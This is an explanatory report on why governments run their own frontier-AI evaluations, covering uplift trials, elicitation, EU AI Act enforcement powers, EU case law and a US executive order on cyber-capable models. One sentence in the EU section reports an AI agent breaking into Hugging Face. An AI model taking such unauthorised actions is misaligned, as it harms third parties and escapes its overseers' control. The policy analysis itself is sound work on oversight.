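# Why governments test AI models themselves instead of relying on each other's results

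## What it means for one government to rely on another's AI tests

Since late 2023, several governments have tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a corporate network. Testers call these structured tests evaluations. Only a few companies make such models, so the governments mostly test the same ones. Microsoft described its testing partnerships with the American and British governments in a single announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

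Governments trade methods, run some tests together and read each other's reports, but even close allies seldom accept a partner's result in place of their own test. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested that countries could specialise by region or by theme, but this has rarely happened. In the autumn of 2026 there was even a dispute over who should test first. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers saw them, as the journalist Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). It had backed down by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

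### The testing bodies and the Network

Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The American tester is part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most people still know it as CAISI. The European Union's tester is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Unlike the other two, it is also a regulator that can demand information and impose sanctions.

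These bodies meet in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Ten countries and the European Union announced it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it first convened in San Francisco that November. The members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in the first week of December 2025. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the public announcement to 8 December, while the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* is dated 9 December. In July 2026 the members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and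 open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany and Italy, which were both part of the Seoul announcement, are not on that list, and neither is China.

### A government test, step by step

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The usual tool is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it.

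The government first needs access to the model. In the United States, developers grant this through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 CAISI signed new ones with xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new agreements provide for pre-deployment access, meaning access before the developer releases the model. They also let developers hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop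 a model from helping with harmful requests. If they stay on, the model may refuse most of the novices' requests, and the testers learn about the safeguards but little about what the model could teach.

One institute could in principle share its pre-deployment access to models with another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should not share this access with the Network by default. A leak could help commercial or geopolitical rivals, and companies might stop cooperating with an institute they no longer trusted.

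The threat model comes next. It describes who might use the AI model to cause which harm, and how. "A novice makes a weapon" is too vague to test, because the novice could be an English graduate or a programmer with a science degree, and could be working at a computer or in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did longer computing tasks. None of them did laboratory work. Governments could agree on one threat model and test against it together, but they may well keep theirs separate where it draws on intelligence about particular groups. The Network has not settled whether evaluations should always start from a threat model. UK AISI's *International consensus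 and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question under the name "risk models".

The testers must also draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. They try better prompts, add tools, allow more attempts or raise the computing budget. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. AISI found that on a public set of software tasks in late 2024, the best outside tooling raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal set-up, and it acknowledges that its own results may generally understate what models can do. In an uplift study, participants do some of the elicitation themselves, and those who question a chatbot badly get less out of it. A partner who receives the result needs to know how the testers did this work. For example, when AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, they switched off system-level safeguards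 on the American comparison models, so those models' scores do not describe the versions the public uses (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But elicitation methods are awkward to share because, as Thurnherr points out, a technique that brings out a dangerous ability in a test would also bring it out for someone who wanted to use it.

Running the test means randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies, most of them randomised trials. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Practitioners described problems that a drug trial would not have. The developer may update the model halfway through, and AI tools are now so common that it is hard to keep a comparison group from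 using them.

AISI, for example, has reported that non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the same ratio can come from different success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. If 2% had succeeded, it would mean about 9%. A government that received the ratio without the underlying counts could not tell these situations apart, and it might reasonably act differently in each.

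Someone then has to judge what the result means, and careful people can disagree. A feasible protocol is only a document, and carrying it out takes hands-on skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest trial so far of novices doing complex biological work in a physical laboratory. Access to AI did not improve completion of the main sequence of tasks. But so few people in either group finished that this is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, and exploratory analyses indicated that the AI group got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One official could conclude from this trial and the AISI result that the need for hands-on skill still protects the public, while another could conclude that this protection is weakening. Both results also concern models from 2025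 or earlier, and newer models could change either.

Last, the government decides what to do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AISI cannot require changes to a model or block its release, so it uses its findings to advise and persuade. The AI Office can go further. In its contribution to the Network's 2026 discussions, France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask at the outset which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. Deciding what to do is the hardest step to hand over to another government. Thurnherr, who favours a good deal of sharing, accepts that how much risk to tolerate is a political choice that each country may rightly want to make for itself.

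A government can rely on a partner for some steps in the chain and do the others itself. CAISI could accept AISI's trial data but draw its own conclusions from them. It could also accept AISI's finding on biology and repeat only the test of the safeguards.

### Four degrees of cooperation

The mildest form of cooperation is sharing methods. In the novice example, AISI would give CAISI its tasks and scoring rules, and CAISI would run its own trial. Much of the Network's visible work involves sharing methods. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, which covers choosing benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, elicitation and record-keeping. In November, NIST published a national draft on the kind of test used in the novice example, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The draft is open for public comment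 until 22 February 2027.

Sharing results goes a step further. AISI sends CAISI its figures, and CAISI may use them as it likes. At the Network's first meeting, participants committed to sharing results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves them much discretion. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share results after a model's release, but considers them too sensitive to share with the Network by default before release, when they would be most useful to a partner hoping to skip a test.

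A government relies on another's AI test when it uses the result in its own decision instead of repeating the test. For example, CAISI would be relying on AISI if it canceled its own novice trial and used AISI's finding in its assessment. It could do this for one model and still test the next one itself.

Mutual recognition is a standing agreement between governments to accept each other's findings that meet set conditions. For novice trials, the conditions might include a minimum sample size, a fixed model version and an agreed comparison group. Any trial that met them would count in both countries, whoever ran it.

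Agreements between testing bodies mostly stop short of relying on each other's results. When the American and British institutes became partners in 2024, they planned to develop a common approach to testing, exchange staff, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, contains no promise by either side to accept the other's findings. Joint tests don't show such reliance either, because both governments take part and neither has to trust work it did not see. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. That order seems sensible, though a government could try relying on another's results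 for a single low-stakes test well before it signs anything.

### The reasons governments give

Governments defend separate testing mainly on three grounds: legal duty, national security and different threats.

The argument that a government has a legal duty to run its own tests is strongest where a statute gives a body a task. The EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, and the AI Office has to enforce the Act. But relying on another government's test differs from delegation, in which an authority hands over a test, or the judgment based on it, that the law assigns to that authority. A law can forbid an authority to let the US government decide whether a model is too dangerous and still allow it to use US test results as evidence. The legal argument is much harder to make for Britain, because AISI has no comparable enforcement duty.

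National security raises two concerns. The first is that sensitive information could leak. CAISI develops its methods with the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies, and AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. The second concern, which gets less attention, is that a government cannot check another's result if the method is secret, which gives it a fair reason to run the test again. Commercial interests complicate this further. CAISI's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and a foreign regulator might want to know how much that task influences what CAISI chooses to test.

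How far different threats justify separate tests depends heavily on what is being tested. Network members agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. If Britain has tested a model's filters only in English, France has good reason to test them in French. Different threats are a weak reason to repeat the novice trial, because a protocol that works in Britain also works in France, and an epidemic would not stay in the country where it began.

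Some repetition is useful regardless of concerns about sovereignty. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" and argues that in a young field several institutes should examine the same methods and results, or they may all share one mistake. The contrast between AISI's writing task and the laboratory trial supports this, since either alone would have given a one-sided picture. This justifies planning second tests with a different design more than it justifies two institutes running much the same trial because neither will use the other's results.

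### Judging an objection

An institution can give any of these reasons sincerely, or use it to protect its budget or its privileged access to companies. Outsiders cannot easily observe motives, so it is more useful to examine the objection itself, using four questions. A poor answer does not prove bad faith, since officials sometimes have reasons they cannot publish, but it does put the burden of proof on them.

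1. Does the objection name a duty that reliance would breach, or a harm that it would cause? "Our statute requires us to make this finding ourselves" can be checked against the statute. "We need a sovereign capability" names neither a duty nor a harm, although someone might be able to turn it into an argument that does.

2. Does the government apply it to other outside evidence? The obvious comparison is with developers' own tests. California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations, and Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift results, including Anthropic's, often omit key details of method for safety reasons. A government that gives weight to a company's account of its own product, and none to an ally's trial of the same product, has some explaining to do.

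3. Is there a condition under which it would lapse? A tester might say that it would accept the novice trial if it received the raw counts, the exact model version and a secure briefing on the tasks. That is an objection a partner can work to meet. If no amount of evidence or access would be enough, the objection was probably never about the quality of the test.

4. Does it cover only the step it concerns? Secrecy about the tasks in a bioweapons trial is a reason to withhold the tasks. It does not by itself justify withholding the finding, and AISI published its 4.7 figure while it kept the details of its high-risk tasks to itself. Canada's institute proposes a similar line for evaluators in general: explain the purpose and method of a test, and hold back hazardous datasets and the tricks that defeat safeguards.

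## The European Union: a legal power to test general-purpose models

The AI Act does not require the European Union's AI Office to test anything, although the EU is where one would most expect a government to be legally obliged to run its own tests. The Act binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the AI Office has been able to enforce these companies' duties since 2 August 2026.

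### Who has to test, and for what

The Act requires companies to test the general-purpose AI models they provide if those models have systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The provider must "perform model evaluation" (*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the threshold for the category at 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used in training. The Commission can add other models, for instance because they have very many users. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model before its training is complete.

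A different provision covers the AI Office's own testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office "may conduct evaluations" in two situations, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information the Commission requested from the provider is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to conduct evaluations on its behalf.

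Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act are still current law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems and gave the AI Office new tasks, but it did not change these articles, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The Act says that the AI Office "may" test models, which largely leaves it free to rely on other people's results. If a British trial persuades the Office that a model gives novices little help with biological weapons, it can leave that model alone and work on another one without special permission. Where the question is compliance, the Act makes the official test a fallback for cases that documents cannot settle. The Commission must still supervise providers competently, and EU courts have long required the institutions to examine the facts of a case carefully and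 impartially. Those duties are a reason to read the British report closely and perhaps ask for the data, but not to recruit a hundred novices and repeat the trial.

Two other articles allow cooperation with foreign bodies. Article 39 allows testing bodies in a non-EU country to do the work of EU-approved ones for high-risk AI systems, if the Union has an agreement with that country. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality arrangements. Neither fits general-purpose models well. Article 39 has no counterpart for them, and the omission could be deliberate. Article 78 covers "regulatory authorities", and neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator in the ordinary sense. Still, both articles suggest that Europe's legislators did not want to keep foreign findings out.

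A better argument for European tests concerns the risks that the AI Office has to look for. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four risks that its signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

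Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", if the harm can spread at scale. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four risks.

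A foreign body focused on national security has little reason to test whether a model discriminates against job applicants in Spain or manipulates people in Polish or Greek. The EU's wider definition of risk therefore justifies European tests, but only for the risks that partners leave out. This suggests that the EU could use partners' biology results and assign its own testers to manipulation and fundamental rights.

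### An imagined case, from alert to fine

Suppose AISI runs its novice trial on a new American model sold in the EU and finds that the model helps novices a great deal. AISI sends the AI Office a report with the main figures but not the tasks, and the AI Office has run no tests of its own. How far could the AI Office rely on the British result in a case against the company?

Another government's test result could lead the European Commission to investigate a model. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can send it a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative. The panel does not have to test the model itself.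 It does need a majority of its members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 votes when the panel is full. "Reason to suspect" is a low bar, and a competent test by another government, such as the United States, should meet it if the panel knows enough about the test to give reasons. The alert allows the Commission to use its powers to investigate but doesn't oblige it to act.

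Next the Commission would probably write to the company. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can ask for the documents that a provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. This could get round the British government's reluctance to share, because testers normally discuss their findings with the developer. The Commission could ask the company what AISI had told it, what it changed as a result and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. The company would have to answer, and could be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It would surely object if its agreement with the British government required secrecy. Article 91 has no exception for such agreements, but nobody knows how a court would rule.

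If the answers were insufficient, or the alert serious enough, the AI Office could evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, gives it broad access on paper. The Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the systems that host the model, and anything else the company's own employees can access. The company may not impose technical limits that hinder the test. The Commission can also require the company to switch off its logs so that the company cannot see what the testers ask.

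At this stage the British report would mostly help the AI Office decide what to test. The Office could accept the finding on novices and examine only whether the safeguards work on the version that Europeans use, which would take a much smaller team than a new trial.

The Commission might be able to go further and appoint AISI itself as its independent expert. Article 92 sets no nationality requirement, and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a professor at Oxford. But the experts must be independent of every AI provider, and before an appointment the Commission has to take into account any contracts between the expert and a provider during at least the previous 12 months. AISI and CAISI get their models through agreements with the companies they would be judging. These agreements would not necessarily disqualify them, because the Commission only has to weigh such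 ties and a voluntary testing agreement is not a consultancy contract. The company could still submit reasoned objections. The expert would also have to accept EU rules on professional secrecy and information security, which a US government agency such as CAISI seems unlikely to do.

The next step is the only place where the Act explicitly requires a European evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk where "the evaluation carried out in accordance with Article 92" has raised serious and substantiated concern (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, 2024). The Commission therefore could not make the company strengthen its biology filters on the basis of a British trial alone. The AI Office, or an expert it had appointed, would have to evaluate the model first. But the article does not set a minimum size for that evaluation or require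 it to ignore others' findings, so a short test that confirmed the British result on the European version might well be enough.

Article 93 separately allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, and does not tie those powers to an evaluation. Read literally, the article would let the Commission take a model off the market based on foreign evidence, even though the Commission could not use the same evidence to order a better filter. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this, and a court would probably want at least as much proof for the harsher measure.

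The Commission's implementing regulation also allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks right on a first examination, and it does not have to evaluate the model beforehand. A partner's result would be most useful here, because a novice trial takes far longer than an emergency allows. However, a model can be dangerous even though its provider has done everything the Act requires, and the British trial would be evidence of the danger rather than of an infringement.

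Many cases would end before an order was issued. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a company can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and that the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. He compares this to the settlements that companies reach in EU competition cases. A British result could help the Commission a lot in such a negotiation, because the Commission would only have to convince the company that the concern has merit.

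To impose a fine, however, the Commission would have to show that the provider broke a rule, for example by assessing biological risk so carelessly that it missed what AISI found. The British trial would be strong evidence in such a case, but would not be enough on its own. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts that at more than €9 billion for a company the size of Google's parent, Alphabet.

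The company could also challenge the trial. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may run to 50 pages plus evidence. Good lawyers would use many of those pages to ask how many novices took part, how many dropped out, which version of the model they used, and whether a "feasible" score meant anything in practice. If AISI had supplied only an odds ratio, the Commission could not answer these questions.

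### What an EU court would ask

The company could then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An early issue would be the law on delegation, which rests on two judgments.

The older one, *Meroni*, dates from 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run a levy scheme for scrap iron. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The judges held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, under strict review, but not wide discretion that amounted to making policy. They also noted the High Authority's statement that it adopted the Brussels bodies' data without being able to add anything to them.

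In 2014 the court applied the principle less strictly. The United Kingdom, then a member state, had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The court upheld the power because the legislation set precise conditions on it and judges could review how the agency used it.

Neither judgment stops the Commission from using a British trial as evidence. *Meroni* reserves for the institution the kind of policy choice involved in deciding how much biological risk Europe should tolerate. The number of novices who produced a workable protocol is a measurement, though it depends on the judgment of whoever at AISI chose the threat model and decided what counted as workable. The Commission can examine those judgments, disagree with them and give its own weight to the result. It would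 be in legal trouble if, like the High Authority, it took over a partner's verdict with no ability to question it.

A rule that a British verdict of "unsafe" automatically counts as a European one would conflict with *Meroni*. The ESMA judgment would be little help, because ESMA is an EU agency that answers to EU judges and AISI is not. So the delegation cases barely restrict reliance on findings, but they do limit mutual recognition, at least of verdicts, unless the EU legislates for it or concludes an agreement.

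Secret evidence is a more serious problem. The company is entitled to every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential passages blacked out. A small number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file unredacted if they promise not to pass the contents on, though the Commission can require them to read it on its premises. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the company's defence. The right of access also does not cover the confidential information, correspondence and internal documents of the Commission and other competent authorities. It is unclear whether "other competent authorities" could include a foreign institute. Even if it could, the Commission would struggle to base a fine on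 documents it withheld this way, since it has to disclose what it cites.

The European Commission's regulation also gives foreign governments a reason not to share documents, because anyone who supplies them voluntarily thereby agrees that the Commission may grant this kind of access to them. The rule refers to "natural or legal persons" and was probably written with companies in mind, and the UK government might be able to negotiate special terms. As the rule stands, though, AISI would have to accept that a technology company's experts could see the bioweapons tasks it withholds from the public. The American government would be just as reluctant to expose its classified benchmarks in this way.

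The court has dealt with this problem in sanctions cases. In 2013 it ruled on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because a United Nations committee had put him on a sanctions list. It held that a freeze needs a sufficiently solid factual basis. Judges can ask for confidential evidence and take account of real security concerns, but if the EU authority cannot produce the evidence, they rule on the material they have. Kadi won because the authorities had no evidence to support their allegations against him.

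In a 2017 judgment on the Tamil Tigers, the Sri Lankan separatist group, the court dealt more directly with reliance. It accepted that the EU's member states, acting together in the Council, could base a terrorist listing on the decision of an authority outside the EU, but only after verifying that this authority had respected the rights of the defence.

Both cases concerned sanctions, and the Tamil Tigers judgment concerned a foreign legal decision rather than a measurement, so an EU court may be less strict about a randomised trial. Even so, the judgments suggest that the Commission can use a foreign finding if it has checked the finding and can show a judge how. A court would probably accept an AISI report with its full data and methods, but would almost certainly reject a CAISI letter about a classified test that had gone badly.

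This objection is principled, but it applies to any secret evidence, whether foreign or domestic. If the AI Office made a company switch off its logs, ran its own secret test and fined the company based on the results, the company's lawyers would demand to see that test too. The problem also arises only when the Commission acts against a company. When the AI Office reads a reassuring British report and decides to test another model first, no company is accused, there is no file to inspect, and it is hard to see who would challenge the decision in court. So EU law is least of an obstacle to skipping a test because a partner has already done it well, which is the form of reliance that would save the most work.

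Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle when the AI Office shares information abroad. The office has to protect the business secrets it obtains from companies, and it can pass confidential material to foreign regulators only under a suitable arrangement. A British institute that gave the AI Office its full data might get little back, which could easily discourage it from sharing even if the exchange was legal.

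### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office is small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that in July 2026 it had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that, not long before, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told Parliament that the safety unit had "over 40" staff, most with technical backgrounds. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

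The Digital Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but guarantees no particular sum, because the entitlement does not override the budgetary procedure. It also makes the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

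The Office also hires outside experts. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, split into lots that included the risks in the Code of Practice. By using contractors, the Commission has accepted that people outside the institution can do the measuring, so it is harder for it to argue that a measurement loses its value because its own officials did not take it. It can fairly reply that a contractor follows its instructions and hands over all the data, while a foreign government does neither. But a partner government could agree to do both.

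The AI Office began enforcement on 24 August by sending its first formal requests for information, three weeks after it gained the power to penalise companies for bad answers. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and model training. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He is a lawyer who represents such providers in the EU, and he found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied.

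The Commission does not seem to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine since then. Only four months have passed, and in an ordinary compliance case the Act puts evaluation after information requests. The Commission says the Office had already held a year of "technical compliance dialogues" before August, in which it received information from providers and pressed them to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risk.

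Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A round of more than 30 letters is broader, but it gives the Office a baseline for choosing where to look harder. There was already one candidate from July, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. A European association of small technology companies complained that Europe had stayed silent about the break-in.

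The AI Office's difficulties getting access to models were most obvious before August, when it could only ask. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in the spring, while EU officials were considering the cybersecurity risks of such systems. Anthropic was slower with Mythos, a model that had caused particular concern. A Commission spokesperson promised that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit. Officials were calmer at a parliamentary committee on 6 May, where the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, reminded members that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August if it wanted to operate in the EU.

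The new powers only partly settle that argument. The Commission can now demand access to a model on the European market and fine a company that refuses. Its powers before a release are less clear. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although some of the provider's duties begin earlier, including the duty to assess systemic risk. AISI and CAISI do much of their most useful work before release. Unless companies voluntarily give the AI Office early access, British and American results may be the only independent evidence it can get about a model before Europeans start to use it.

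That dependence gives the EU a practical reason to build its own capacity, whatever the Act requires. The companies with the most capable models are mostly American, and the US government dislikes European fines. When the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". If the Commission used a CAISI report to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, CAISI might not send it another. AISI would have to worry too, because its access depends on the same companies' goodwill. Both institutes could keep sharing reassuring results while delaying damaging ones, and an AI Office without its own testers would have trouble noticing.

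## The United States: model testing as a national-security task

No federal law requires AI developers to let the American government test their models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that in July 2026 Congress was considering proposals to require this for certain models. Congress does not appear to have passed any of them. The safety commitments that the White House announced in December are also voluntary. American officials test what companies agree to show them, and since June 2026 the White House has moved a growing part of this work towards the security agencies.

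### CAISI's agreements with developers

By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements provide for early access to models, often in versions with reduced safeguards, as well as tests after release and joint research. NIST had by then reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. In 2025 the Commerce Department instructed CAISI to concentrate on risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

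A single evaluation can involve many agencies. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and CAISI runs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, through which other agencies join the tests and comment on them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI is too small to hire all this expertise itself. For instance, few people outside the Energy Department's weapons laboratories can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is right.

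The developer may then improve its product, but it doesn't have to. As Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, nobody at the companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. As of July, its tasks were not written into law either, so a commerce secretary could drop them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in late June, would put CAISI's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors. Frontier developers would need such an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

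A foreign partner would also want to know whether CAISI is allowed to share its results. NIST's May announcement describes information-sharing and a better understanding of AI "in government", and does not mention other countries. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI also depends on the companies' goodwill, which gives it a legitimate reason to withhold some results even from a trusted ally. But outsiders have little chance of finding out how much it withholds because of the agreements. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

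### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about defending American computer networks, but one section sets up a procedure for testing models that are very good at hacking. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The procedure starts with a test. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, had 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This one covers only hacking, so tests for biological and chemical risks still fall under CAISI's agreements.

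The NSA's director next sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the NSA director also decides which models cross the threshold. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), interprets it to mean that the director does, which seems to be the usual reading. The agencies must consult NIST, CAISI's parent, about the scheme as a whole, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST on this decision, so CAISI, America's main civilian tester, has no guaranteed say in which models count.

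The voluntary part begins only after this, when a developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. That period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

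Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose them together, and the order sets no criteria for the choice. The order does not exclude foreign testing institutes, but its stated purpose suits an American bank or power company much better. A foreign institute chosen as a partner would also still receive the model after the American agencies, as the White House tried to arrange for British testers in the autumn.

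The order rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, so a developer can decline to participate and still release its model.

A company cannot refuse the label, however. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Cooley contrasts this with the EU's published criteria. A company can work out from its own computing records whether it has passed the EU's threshold, while in the United States it has to ask. Training compute is a crude guide to how well a model hacks, so the American benchmark may well be the better measure, but outsiders cannot confirm that.

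### How voluntary the system is

The order does not penalize developers for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those who do may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners.

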